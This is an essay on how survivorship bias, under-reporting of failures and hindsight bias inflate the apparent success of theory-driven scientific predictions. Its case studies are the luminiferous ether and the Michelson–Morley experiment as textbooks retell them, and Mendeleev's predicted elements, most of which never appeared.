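# Selection bias and survivorship in retellings of successful scientific predictions

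## How a record of predictions becomes skewed

A theory-driven prediction is a claim, derived from a theory, that some object or effect exists that nobody has yet observed. For example, Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table of the elements and described the elements that would fill them. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. Paul Dirac's equation for the electron led him to predict a particle of opposite charge. Textbooks and popular histories repeat these successes far more often than they mention predictions that failed, were never tested or were dropped by the scientists who made them. In several cases, the same scientist made both kinds of prediction with the same method.

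Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter. Here the group is all theory-driven predictions, and the ones that pass are those that came true.

The error matters outside the history of science because some writers on AI risk rely on the famous cases. Their argument, which can be called the argument from physics, is that physical theory has predicted things such as new planets and particles before anyone observed them, so we can trust theory about advanced AI, which nobody has seen yet. The strength of this argument depends on how often such predictions have been right, and we cannot calculate that rate from a handful of celebrated successes.

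### Ten winners

*The 10 greatest predictions in physics* (Appell, 2021), published in the magazine Physics World, is a typical collection of successes. It runs from Isaac Newton's derivation of the laws of planetary motion to the dark matter that Vera Rubin and Kent Ford inferred from the Andromeda galaxy in 1970. Appell presents all ten as successes, although physicists still do not know what dark matter is. He calls any such list "somewhat arbitrary" and makes no claim about how often theorists are right. The list becomes misleading when a reader treats it as a representative sample of predictions.

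Four of the ten are not theory-driven predictions in the sense above. Newton derived three laws that Johannes Kepler had already found. James Clerk Maxwell calculated a speed for electromagnetic waves and compared it with speeds of light that Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault had measured. In 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades, and Appell concedes that "strictly speaking this was a postdiction". Rubin and Ford began by observing the unexpected speed of a galaxy's outer stars. The other six fit the definition better. For example, Siméon-Denis Poisson worked out in 1818 that, if light were a wave, a bright spot would appear in the middle of a disc's shadow. He thought this absurd and meant it to refute the wave theory. Fred Hoyle predicted an energy level of the carbon nucleus in 1953, and Brian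 Josephson predicted a current between two separated superconductors in 1962.

The article mentions failures only as background. It includes the rival theory of light, which implied total darkness behind the disc, to make Poisson's spot surprising. Astronomers had also tried to explain Mercury's drift by an unseen planet, much as they had explained the motion of Uranus by Neptune, but the article gives that planet only three words and doesn't name it.

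A list of successful predictions shows that theory sometimes correctly predicts things no one has yet observed, and that this has happened in optics, nuclear physics and superconductivity. It doesn't show how often predictions succeed, because the list would look the same whether physicists had made a dozen serious predictions since Newton or ten thousand.

Calculating how often predictions succeed requires the *denominator*, the full set of predictions made. The *base rate* is the share of that set that came true. Both depend on the *reference class*, the group of past cases to which one compares a new case. A new prediction could be compared with "planets inferred from irregular orbits" or with "everything theoretical physicists have proposed", and there is no reason to expect the same base rate in each.

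Business books offer a parallel. *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality*, a 2014 Scientific American column by Michael Shermer, recounts how the bestseller *Good to Great* picked 11 companies out of 1,435 because their shares had beaten the market, and then looked for what they had in common. From 2001 to 2012, six of the 11 did worse than the market. The economist Gary Smith, whose analysis Shermer reports, says the author should have chosen from the companies as they stood at the start of the period the book studied, without looking at their later performance.

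A sample of successes can still be informative. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, point out that if a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, then cases with the feature succeed more often than cases without it. This follows from Bayes' theorem, but applying the theorem requires a representative sample and some knowledge of the whole population, including the failures. A top ten chosen by taste is not representative, and someone who has read only the top ten lacks that knowledge. Even with both, the reader can infer only which kind of case succeeds more often, not the base rate of success.

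### From notebook to textbook

A prediction reaches a textbook in six steps. Somebody makes it and publishes it, somebody tests it and reports the result, other scientists cite it, and a writer retells it to people outside the field.

The first two steps remove predictions from the record before anyone knows which are false, so they cannot select by outcome directly. A theorist who spots an error discards the work, and a referee may reject an idea that looks wild. If theorists and referees judge well, published predictions come true more often than ideas in notebooks, and anyone calculating a base rate has to choose which of the two sets to use as the denominator.

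Many more predictions drop out because they have not been tested. Tests cost money, and some need instruments that do not exist yet. A prediction that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out is a *pending prediction*. Appell's list is weighted towards predictions that were tested quickly. François Arago looked for Poisson's spot with a flame, filters and a 2 mm metal disc. A group at the California Institute of Technology found Hoyle's energy level some months after he proposed it, and an observation of Josephson's current was in print about nine months after the prediction. A prediction that needs a machine from the next century could not have made the list. Leaving pending predictions out of the denominator gives a higher success rate than counting them as failures, and neither choice is obviously right.

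Failed predictions start to go unrecorded as failures when someone has to report the result. *Hidden failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) gives experimental evidence that people hold such news back. Across five studies with 1,238 people in 11 samples, participants shared their failures less than their successes, even when the failures contained more information. Teachers did the same with lessons from their own work. Physicists may well do better, since they publish searches that find nothing, and rivals are usually happy to report that someone else's predicted particle wasn't found. But a null result often takes the form of a limit ("no such object heavier than this"), and the theorist can then revise the prediction to put the object on the other side of the limit without anyone recording a failure.

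Citation probably skews the record more, mainly because scientists cite the work they build on, not because failures embarrass them. When a predicted particle is found, it opens a line of research in which every paper has reason to mention the prediction, whereas an object that turned out not to exist gives later researchers much less to study.

Retelling then skews the record further. Textbooks teach the theories that scientists now accept, so a predicted object that was never found has no natural place in them. Popular histories favour events that fit a plot. In its strongest form, this selective retelling becomes what historians call Whig history, which presents the past as progress towards present beliefs. The failed predictions that remain tend to appear as mistakes that someone else's success corrected, as the unseen planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit does in Appell's article.

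### Correcting the record

One can put the joint effect of these steps into a single ratio. Call the *retelling rate* the chance that a prediction of a given kind, successful or failed, appears in later textbooks and popular accounts. Suppose that S predictions succeeded and F failed, and that the retelling rates are r for successes and q for failures. The retold record then holds r × S successes and q × F failures, so its odds of success are the true odds, S/F, multiplied by r/q. Turning this round gives the selection formula:

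true odds of success = odds in the retold record × (retelling rate of failures ÷ retelling rate of successes)

In an invented example, 10 of 100 predictions succeed and 90 fail, and writers retell half of the successes and 2% of the failures. The record then contains 5 successes and, on average, 1.8 failures, so a reader who counts them gets a success rate of 5 ÷ 6.8, or about 74%, when the true rate is 10%. Multiplying the retold odds of success (5 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.78) by the ratio of the failures' retelling rate to the successes' (0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04) recovers the true odds of about 0.11, or 1 to 9.

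Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If writers retold 5% of the successes and 0.2% of the failures, the record would be a tenth as long and exactly as misleading. But the answer is very sensitive to that ratio. Here is what the same retold record, 74% successes, would imply under different assumptions:

| Successes are retold this many times as often as failures | True success rate |
|---|---|
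| 1 (no bias) | 74% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 25 (the example) | 10% |
| 100 | 2.7% |

A factor of 25 need not come from a single act of suppression, because the rates at each step multiply. After the outcome is known, a prediction can be reported, cited and retold. If a success is a little under three times as likely as a failure to pass each of these three steps, it is 25 times as likely to pass all three.

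Statisticians routinely make this kind of correction. When an outcome is rare, they may collect many of the cases where it occurred and only a small random fraction of the rest, then adjust for the imbalance. Lifchits and colleagues cite this method as a legitimate use of a skewed sample. It works because the researchers know the sampling fractions. Nobody set these fractions for past predictions, so researchers have to estimate them by going back to the failures. If they have only a list of ten successes, the formula gives no definite answer, because it multiplies the retold odds of ten to zero, which are infinite, by a retelling rate of zero for failures.

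### How strongly people under-report failure

Research in other areas of life gives a sense of how large the bias is. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, Kaitlin Woolley, Minhee Kim and Eliana Polimeni, 2026) compares how often things go wrong with how often people think they do. *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes the study's design. About 3,000 participants estimated failure rates in more than 30 domains, including crime, health care and product returns, and the researchers compared the estimates with official statistics. They also searched about 2.4 million news articles, along with social media and consumer reviews, and found that failures appeared there less often than they occur.

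Across the domains in *The Failure Gap*, failure occurred 61% of the time on average, but people estimated about 41%. Participants even believed that National Hockey League teams collectively lose fewer than half of their games, which is impossible because every game has a winner and a loser.

Low estimates of failure might simply reflect optimism, but the experiments are better evidence that the information available to people plays a part. Participants' estimates got worse when they saw reviews or headlines that understated failure, and improved when the sets were accurate. For one painkiller, glowing online reviews lowered estimates of its failure rate from 30% to 7%. *The Failure Gap* gives the true rate as 52%. The tendency to underestimate failure also weakened or reversed for sexual misconduct, which people had begun to discuss openly after the #MeToo movement.

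According to the selection formula, an average true success rate of 39% would look like 59% if successes were about 2.3 times as likely as failures to appear in the record and people simply believed the record they saw. This estimate is crude because it uses averages over very mixed domains, most of the participants came from Western, educated populations, and none of the data concerns physics. It does suggest that a factor of about two arises in ordinary life without any special pressure to tell a good story. Only a count of actual predictions can settle whether the factor for textbooks is closer to two or to 25.

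Readers may not correct for the slant even when they know about it. Lifchits and colleagues showed some participants five billion-dollar companies with a founder who had graduated from college, and showed others the same five companies with a founder who had dropped out (Spotify, for instance, has one of each). The examples were all true, but participants had to acknowledge that they were one-sided, and the analysis left out those who did not. Participants then bet on whether a graduate or a dropout, drawn from a representative database, had founded a billion-dollar company, with a dollar at stake. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than those who had seen graduates. Most reported medium to high confidence, and many offered a causal explanation that nobody had given them.

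### Knowing how it turned out

A record that leaves out failures overstates how often predictions succeed. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, also distorts how people judge the successes that remain. It makes a prediction that seemed unlikely given what people knew beforehand look like the obvious consequence of a good theory.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiments from 1975. Students received a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that reported one of the outcomes as what had really happened, which was false for three of the groups. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome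 had been, given the passage. In all 24 comparisons, across six versions of the experiment, students who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for a British victory, which was rated 33.8% likely by students who read only the passage and 57.2% likely by those told it had happened. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, describes the average effect as roughly doubling the perceived odds.

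The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more a report of it raised the odds students gave it, so bold scientific predictions should benefit most from the bias. The reported outcome also changed how students judged the evidence. Students who believed the British had won gave more importance to the fact that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who believed they had lost. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney on how historians do the same thing, "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

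In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability in 13 of 16 cases, by 9.2 points on average. In a third experiment, people guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and credited them with foresight in 14 of 16 cases. People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, subjects estimated the probabilities of various events. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. Scientists who recall, decades later, how confident everyone was before a test may make the same mistake.

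Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failed replication also deals with depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost identical words, so the two may not be independent. The size of the effect in this design is therefore uncertain. There is much broader evidence that the bias exists. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*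 (2025), Fischhoff's own review, cites findings in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and court judgments, among other settings.

The same review reports that warning people about the bias "has no discernible effect". Helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better. For a famous prediction, that means reading what its author and critics wrote before the test, alongside what they wrote about predictions that failed.

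## The ether in physics and in textbooks

Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium that fills all space, the luminiferous ("light-bearing") ether. Nobody had observed the ether, but physicists inferred it from the wave theory of light. It was therefore a theory-driven prediction, and it failed. Unlike most failed predictions, it still appears in many introductions to modern physics, usually as background to an experiment that supposedly led Albert Einstein to relativity. Historical documents provide little support for that story.

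### Why light seemed to need a medium

Sound is a vibration of the air, so it can't cross a vacuum, but Robert Boyle found in the seventeenth century that light can. In *Michael Nielsen* (2026), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the quantum-computing pioneer traces the ether to this puzzle, since if light is also a vibration, something in the vacuum has to vibrate. By the late nineteenth century, the ether had become part of the wave theory of light. The American physicist Albert Michelson opened *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1881) by stating that the theory "assumes the existence of a medium called the ether", whose vibrations produce both heat and light.

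The ether also helped to explain measurements. Because the earth moves, astronomers have to tilt a telescope very slightly to catch the light of a star, an effect called aberration. Light travels more slowly in water than in air, so on the simplest wave account the tilt should grow by a third in a telescope filled with water. George Airy tried this and found no change. Augustin Fresnel had already proposed a rule that accounts for the result. He supposed that the ether stands still in space, but that a moving transparent substance carries the ether inside it along at a fraction of its own speed:

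fraction = (n² − 1) ÷ n²

Here n is the refractive index, which measures how much the substance slows light. For water n is about 4/3, so the fraction is 7/16, or about 44%. For air n is barely above 1, so the fraction is almost zero. Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in flowing water and found the partial drag that Fresnel's rule gives. Michelson and Edward Morley confirmed his result in 1886.

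After results like these, physicists argued much more about how the ether behaved than about whether it existed. Dmitri Mendeleev even proposed that it was a chemical element. In 1887 Michelson and Morley wrote in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* that "there can hardly be question that the ether can and does pass through metals". In 1892, five years after an experiment had gone against Fresnel's theory, the Dutch theorist Hendrik Lorentz told Lord Rayleigh in a letter that without it "we should have no adequate theory at all". Gerald Holton quotes the letter in *Einstein, Michelson, and the "Crucial" Experiment* (1969).

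### The experiment of 1887

If the ether stands still, the earth moves through it at about 30 kilometres a second, and an "ether wind" should blow through every laboratory. Its effect on light that travels out and back depends on the square of the ratio of the earth's speed to the speed of light, and that square is about one part in 100 million. James Clerk Maxwell had challenged experimenters to detect an effect this small, and Michelson invented the interferometer to do so. A half-reflecting glass plate splits a beam of light into two beams at right angles. Mirrors send both back to the plate, where they recombine and form a pattern of bright and dark bands called fringes. If one beam falls another wavelength behind the other, the pattern shifts by one fringe.

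To work out the expected shift, let V be the speed of light in the ether, v the speed of the earth and D the distance from the plate to each mirror. The beam that runs along the earth's direction of motion takes a time D/(V − v) to go out and D/(V + v) to return. Adding the two times and multiplying by V gives the distance the light covers in the ether, which is very nearly 2D(1 + v²/V²). The other beam runs across the motion. Its mirror moves on while the light is travelling, so the light follows two slanting lines with a total length of very nearly 2D(1 + v²/2V²). The beam along the motion therefore travels further by D × v²/V². Turning the instrument through 90 degrees swaps the beams and reverses the difference, which gives:

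expected shift = 2D × v²/V²

With D measured in wavelengths of light, the answer comes out in fringes.

In Michelson's first attempt, in April 1881, the interferometer's arm length D was about 2 million wavelengths, so the expected shift was 0.04 of a fringe. Michelson had expected twice as much because he had overlooked the slanting path of the light that travelled across the Earth's motion. Alfred Potier pointed out the mistake, and Lorentz later analysed it in detail. Because of vibration, Michelson could see the fringes in the city only for brief moments, even at two in the morning. He announced that the hypothesis of a stationary ether was wrong, but he and Morley later conceded that others might well question the result because the expected effect was so small.

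For the second attempt, Michelson and Morley mounted the optical parts on a stone slab 1.5 metres square and 0.3 metres thick, which floated on mercury so that it could turn without twisting. Four mirrors at each corner sent the light back and forth until each path was about 11 metres long, or 20 million wavelengths. The expected shift was now 0.4 of a fringe. A wooden cover kept out air currents. The slab turned once every six minutes, and the observer read the position of the fringes at sixteen marks without stopping it. They took readings around noon and six in the evening on a few days in July, for about six hours in all.

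Michelson and Morley found that any shift could not be much greater than 0.01 of a fringe. They drew the theoretical curve on their graph at an eighth of its true size, and it was still larger than anything they had measured. The shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the predicted amount and probably less than a fortieth. Because the shift grows with the square of the speed, the earth's speed relative to the ether was probably less than a sixth of its orbital speed.

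In the paper, Michelson and Morley also quote Lorentz's sound warning that physicists should settle so important a question by experiment, not by asking which hypothesis looks more probable or simpler.

### What physicists did with the result

Michelson and Morley concluded that any relative motion between the earth and the ether was "quite small enough entirely to refute Fresnel's explanation of aberration", not that there was no ether. George Stokes had proposed instead that the ether near the ground moves with the earth, which would leave no ether wind there to detect, but Lorentz had shown that Stokes's assumptions contradicted one another. Lorentz's own compromise would also fail if the ether was at rest relative to the ground. Michelson and Morley therefore suggested repeating the test on an isolated mountain peak, where there might still be some wind. They also promised to repeat it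 every three months, in case the motion of the whole solar system had cancelled the earth's orbital motion in July.

Michelson and Morley never repeated their measurements at three-month intervals as they had planned. Holton relates that Michelson called the experiment a "failure" and consoled himself that it had at least produced the interferometer. He used it to measure lengths with great precision, and won the 1907 Nobel Prize for his optical instruments and the measurements he made with them. Neither he nor his Swedish hosts mentioned the ether experiments when he received the prize.

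Other physicists tried to reconcile the result with the ether. Oliver Lodge wrote that the experiment "may have to be explained away". Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that moving objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect, an idea that Michelson found "rather artificial". In 1897 Michelson looked for a difference in ether drag between two heights and again found nothing. Thirty years later he wrote that he still clung a little to the "beloved old ether", which physicists had abandoned. Dayton Miller kept searching in the 1920s and believed he had detected an ether wind on Mount Wilson in California. Later analysts attributed his readings to temperature.

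Einstein called the ether "superfluous" in his 1905 paper on relativity, which is a weaker claim than that an experiment had refuted it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Nielsen points out that there were many theories of the ether and that the 1887 result ruled out only some of them. Patel suggested that no experiment could have distinguished Lorentz's final version from relativity. Nielsen thought this too strong, and cited measurements of muons from about 1940, long after most physicists had dropped the ether. The measurements showed that muons, short-lived particles made high in the atmosphere, decay more slowly when they move fast, as relativity requires. Nielsen guessed that Lorentz would have tried to patch his theory again.

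The ether is hard to score as a failed prediction. The predicted 0.4-fringe shift failed within a week of observation, but physicists abandoned the prediction that a medium exists over decades, and no single test settled it. The ethers of Fresnel, Stokes and Lorentz could also count as three failures instead of one. A list of failed predictions that included only clear refutations would leave out much of this case.

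### How textbooks tell it

In the much tidier textbook version, Michelson and Morley showed that light travels at the same speed in all directions, physicists were baffled, and Einstein solved the puzzle with relativity. Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize for experimental work, gave this account in a 1949 tribute to Einstein, writing that the theory started "essentially in a generalization from Michelson's experiment".

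Holton found very little evidence that the Michelson-Morley experiment led Einstein to special relativity. Einstein's 1905 paper mentions unsuccessful attempts to detect the earth's motion through the "light medium", but it doesn't name this experiment or any other. The paper opens with the current that appears in a wire when a magnet and the wire move relative to each other. The existing theory gave one explanation if the magnet moved and another if the wire moved, although the current was the same. Einstein objected to this asymmetry, which other physicists had not regarded as a serious defect.

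Einstein's later recollections also suggest that Michelson's experiment was not his main influence. In 1950 he told the physicist Robert Shankland that he had learned of the experiment only after 1905, and that aberration and Fizeau's measurements in moving water had influenced him most. "They were enough," he said. Two years later he was less sure when he had heard of the experiment, and said "I guess I just took it for granted that it was true". In a letter for the centenary of Michelson's birth, he described the experiment's influence on him as "rather indirect". These are the memories of a man in his seventies, and elsewhere Einstein credited the experiment with considerable influence. But the recollections are consistent with the 1905 paper, and Holton gives more weight to the considered letter than to the conversations.

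Allan Franklin (2016), in *Physics Textbooks Don't Always Tell the Truth*, finds good evidence that Einstein knew of Michelson's experiment before 1905, but agrees that it was not crucial to the theory's origin. He also reports that the historian Richard Staley disagrees and gives the experiment a more central role, citing a 1908 letter in which Einstein said that without the predicament the experiment had created, nobody would have seen relativity as even half a salvation. Einstein's remark concerns why other physicists took the theory seriously, and the textbooks are closer to the truth about that than about the theory's origin. Max Planck noted in 1907 that Michelson's experiment was still the only experimental support for relativity.

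The studies don't seem to give a figure for how many textbooks get this wrong. Holton called the textbooks "virtually unanimous" and quoted examples almost at random from his own shelf. Krause (2005), in *The Understanding of Michelson's Experiment*, reports that Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch found much the same in the 1990s, again without numbers. Holton also noticed that no author he quoted states outright that the experiment caused the theory. They put the two side by side and leave the reader to infer the link, which would make the error hard to count.

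Corrections can go wrong in the same way. Time's *The Origin of Relativity* reported Holton's finding, but also said Michelson and Morley had shown that the speed of light doesn't depend on the motion of its source, which they had not tested because their lamp turned with the stone. Patel's introduction to the Nielsen interview says Einstein claimed not to have heard of the experiment until after he had the theory, but that is only one of the things Einstein said about it. Nielsen says more carefully that Einstein probably knew of the experiment but was thinking about something else.

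The ether is an example of why counting mentions is not enough to estimate how often failed predictions get retold. The selection formula in the previous section uses the number of failures that readers can recognise as failures. A textbook that introduces the ether only to set up relativity adds instead to the successes readers know about.

The corrected history counts both for and against theory. The textbook version understates what theory achieved in 1905, because it presents Einstein's work as a response to data when he relied much more on theoretical argument. It also hides how confident good theorists had been about the ether, for reasons that looked just as strong to them. *Einstein's Discovery of Special Relativity*, a contribution to the philosophical dispute over Holton's work, accepts Holton's history but denies that it makes discovery a matter of private insight. Einstein may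 have had objective reasons that others could examine, even if those reasons were not experimental.

### Whig history and quasi-history

This kind of storytelling is usually called Whig history, after Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). Butterfield criticized British political historians who sided with Protestants and Whigs, the party they associated with liberty and progress. In a passage quoted in Hull's *In Defense of Presentism* (1979), he accused them of praising revolutions "provided they have been successful" and of producing a story that is "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". The first phrase describes survivorship bias almost exactly. In the history of science, the equivalent is rating past scientists by how much they contributed to modern theories. By that standard, Michelson matters because of relativity, a theory he resisted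 for years.

In chapter XI of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn explained why textbooks in particular are written like this. When scientists replace a fundamental theory, they have to rewrite the textbooks. The new books mention only the parts of earlier work that readers can see as contributions to the new theory's problems. Earlier scientists then seem to have been working on today's problems, and readers can't see that a revolution took place. Kuhn gives the example of Isaac Newton, who credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity produces a motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had said very little about forces, and nothing about a uniform gravitational force that makes bodies fall. Newton's account hid a change in the questions that scientists asked about motion.

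Michelson's question changed in the same way. He wanted to measure how fast the earth moves through the ether, and Collins and Pinch recommend seeing his apparatus as he did, as "an earth speedometer". Textbooks present the experiment as a test of whether the speed of light is constant.

In 1979 the physicist Andrew Whitaker introduced a more specific term, *quasi-history*, for history that a writer has rearranged to follow the logical order in which a student learns the physics. *Physicists and the History of Physics* describes its appeal as a connected set of events that is easy to memorise. The Michelson–Morley story suits this purpose very well. Holton points out that relativity contradicts common sense, so students accept it more readily if a clear experiment seems to have forced it on Einstein. The experiment is also beautiful, which makes it a natural choice for a course with room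 for only one or two.

Philosophers and physicists reinforced teachers' emphasis on the experimental basis of relativity. Empiricist philosophers wanted an example of facts overturning a theory, and Joseph Petzoldt wrote that relativity was "entirely tied" to Michelson's result. In 1921, when Einstein faced hostile personal attacks, the physicist Wilhelm Wien assured German readers that the theory rested on experiment. Einstein also gave Michelson's experiment a prominent place in his popular explanations.

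In *Should the History of Science Be Rated X?* (1974), Stephen Brush asked, only partly in jest, whether teachers should keep historians' work away from young students if historians are right about how scientists behave. A teacher who wants students to see scientists as neutral fact-finders has reason to worry about accurate history. For example, in 1906 Walter Kaufmann published what he took to be an experimental disproof of relativity. Einstein kept his theory, partly because it covered a wider range of phenomena than its rivals. Einstein's theory succeeded, but Michelson also kept a theory he found convincing, and he was wrong.

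Textbooks are selective about other episodes too. Franklin adds that Millikan's experiments on the photoelectric effect did not establish that light comes in particles, although textbooks often say they did. Millikan thought he had confirmed only Einstein's equation. Textbooks also rarely discuss the measurements by Charles Ellis and William Wooster that led Wolfgang Pauli to suggest the neutrino, a prediction that came true. So textbooks can leave out part of a success as well, when it doesn't help to teach the theory.

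### The case for hindsight

The physicist Steven Weinberg, another Nobel laureate, defended using present knowledge to write the history of science. His book *To Explain the World* (2015) judged past scientists by modern standards, and Shells and Pebbles' *Weinberg, Whiggism, and the World in History of Science* (2015) reports that he called Plato "silly" and Aristotle "tedious". The historian Steven Shapin responded with a review titled "Why Scientists Should Not Write History". Weinberg stood by his approach. According to Physics World's *Steven Weinberg defends his Whig view of history* (2016), he warned against imagining that the past was like the present, but held that if historians ignore what we have since learned, "the story we tell has no point".

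His argument depends on a difference between science and politics. Historians can't establish who was right about the proper powers of a king, but physicists can say who was right about the motion of the planets. A letter to The New York Review of Books replied that this confidence depends on when the historian is writing. Could a historian in the early 1900s, before anyone understood radioactivity, have declared Lord Kelvin wrong? The objection shows that verdicts can change, but not that we should avoid giving them. We have much better grounds for rejecting the ether than physicists had for accepting it in 1880.

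Teachers can also argue that they need short accounts. *The Quasi-History of Early Quantum Theory* quotes the view that admitting only scholarly history to textbooks amounts to "a denial of a historical perspective in science teaching". That seems partly right, since few physics courses have time to study Lorentz's correspondence. But Allchin (2004), in *Pseudohistory and Pseudoscience*, objects that many classroom stories also romanticise scientists and exaggerate the drama of their discoveries, and a short account doesn't need to do either. A textbook could say, in no more space than the legend takes, that the experiment played little part in Einstein's thinking but later helped to persuade other physicists.

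Weinberg's opponents have a stronger point about what hindsight leads writers to leave out. A review of his book in The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the historians' worry that such histories "cherry-pick scientists' triumphs" and omit their many wrong turns. This suggests that anyone counting predictions should use present knowledge, as Weinberg does, to score them but not to choose which ones to score. Nobody can mark a prediction as right or wrong without present knowledge, but someone looking for the ancestors of modern physics would easily find Einstein's 1905 paper and might never come across Stokes's ether.

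## Mendeleev's predicted elements

The Russian chemist Mendeleev is far better known for predictions that came true than for his attempt late in life to fit the ether into chemistry. In 1869 he arranged the elements in order of atomic weight, the mass of an atom on a scale where hydrogen weighs 1. Chemical properties recur at intervals in this order, so he could place similar elements in the same column, or group. To keep similar elements together, he had to leave blanks, which he concluded belonged to undiscovered elements. He named several of these after a known element in the same group, adding the Sanskrit word for one, two or three as a prefix. Eka-silicon, for example, was the next element after silicon in its group.

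### Averaging the neighbours

Mendeleev worked mainly by interpolation, estimating an unknown value from known values on either side of it. *Prediction and the Periodic Table* (Scerri and Worrall, 2001) gives the example he used in his textbook. Selenium sits between sulphur (atomic weight 32) and tellurium (127.5) in its column, and between arsenic (75) and bromine (80) in its row. The average of the four is 78.6, and chemists had measured selenium at 79.

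Eka-silicon had three known neighbours: silicon (28), tin (118) and arsenic (75). The fourth, eka-aluminium, was also missing, but the average of its own known neighbours, aluminium, zinc and indium, is 68.4, and Mendeleev put it at 68. That gives:

eka-silicon = (28 + 118 + 75 + 68) ÷ 4 = 72.25

Mendeleev published 72. In 1886 the German chemist Clemens Winkler discovered germanium, which fits the description well in most respects:

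| Property | Eka-silicon, predicted | Germanium, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.6 |
| Atomic volume (atomic weight ÷ density) | 13 | 13.6 |
| Density in g/cm³ | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Oxide | one atom to two of oxygen | one atom to two of oxygen |
| Melting | very hard to melt | melts at about 950°C |

The calculation above is a reconstruction, and Mendeleev did not apply his rule mechanically. Scerri and Worrall find that strict averaging gives different figures from some of those he published, and he never explained the adjustments. Eka-boron needed the most judgement. Stewart (2018) writes in *Mendeleev's predictions* that Mendeleev thought boron an unreliable guide and knew too little about the heavier elements in the column. He therefore relied mainly on the neighbours on either side, calcium (40) and titanium (48). Their average is 44, and scandium, the element later discovered,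 has an atomic weight of 45.

### Three successes and 24 predictions

In the textbook version, Mendeleev predicted three elements and chemists found all three. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium (eka-aluminium) in 1875, Lars Fredrik Nilson discovered scandium in 1879, and Winkler discovered the third. Chemistry World's *Dmitri Mendeleev's table was not the first* gives a typical short version, in which Mendeleev left gaps for elements that were "duly discovered". Isaac Asimov wrote that gallium matched the prediction "to the last property", and that Mendeleev was suddenly the most famous chemist in the world.

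The measurement of gallium's density almost justifies Asimov's enthusiasm. De Boisbaudran first got 4.7 grams per cubic centimetre, but Mendeleev had predicted about 6. Schindler (2013) relates in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev’s periodic table* that de Boisbaudran then realised sodium had contaminated his sample. He measured again and got 5.935.

Gallium did not match Mendeleev's predictions in every property. He expected its melting point to lie between those of indium (about 155°C) and aluminium (660°C), but it is 30°C, so gallium can melt in a warm hand. In 1879 he used a rule he had never applied before to argue that chemists should have expected this. Scerri and Worrall list other errors, such as his prediction that hydrogen sulphide would precipitate scandium from solution.

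The larger omission is the rest of his predictions. Lente (2019), in *Where Mendeleev was wrong*, collects 24 predicted elements from Mendeleev's writings over 35 years. Chemists and physicists later found ten of them:

| Predicted element | Predicted atomic weight | Element found | Actual atomic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-boron | 44 | Scandium (1879) | 45.0 |
| Eka-aluminium | 68 | Gallium (1875) | 69.7 |
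| Eka-silicon | 72 | Germanium (1886) | 72.6 |
| Eka-manganese | 100 | Technetium (1937) | 98 |
| Tri-manganese | 190 | Rhenium (1925) | 186.2 |
| Dvi-tellurium | 212 | Polonium (1898) | 209 |
| Unnamed | none given | Astatine (1940) | 210 |
| Dvi-caesium | 220 | Francium (1939) | 223 |
| Unnamed | none given | Actinium | 227 |
| Eka-tantalum | 235 | Protactinium (1913) | 231.0 |
| Newtonium (the ether) | 0.17 | None | |
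| Coronium | 0.4 | None | |
| Unnamed | 2 | None | |
| Unnamed | 8 | None | |
| Unnamed | 20 | None | |
| Unnamed | 22 | None | |
| Unnamed | 36 | None | |
| Eka-cerium | 54 | None | |
| Eka-molybdenum | 140 | None | |
| Eka-niobium | 146 | None | |
| Eka-cadmium | 155 | None | |
| Eka-iodine | 170 | None | |
| Eka-caesium | 175 | None | |
| Unnamed inert gas (eka-xenon) | 137–180 | None | |

*Dmitri Mendeleev's lost elements* (Oxford University Press) says that historians have "kindly passed over" Mendeleev's failed predictions. Scerri and Worrall call the impression of consistent success a classic product of selection bias.

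### No place for the rare earths

Most of Mendeleev's failed predictions of heavier elements failed because the pattern of his table doesn't fit the rare earths, a run of metals from lanthanum to lutetium that resemble one another so closely that chemists struggled to separate them. He had built the table from alternating rows of seven and eight groups. That pattern works as far as barium, at atomic weight 137, but the rare earths come next, and they don't spread out across the groups as lighter elements do.

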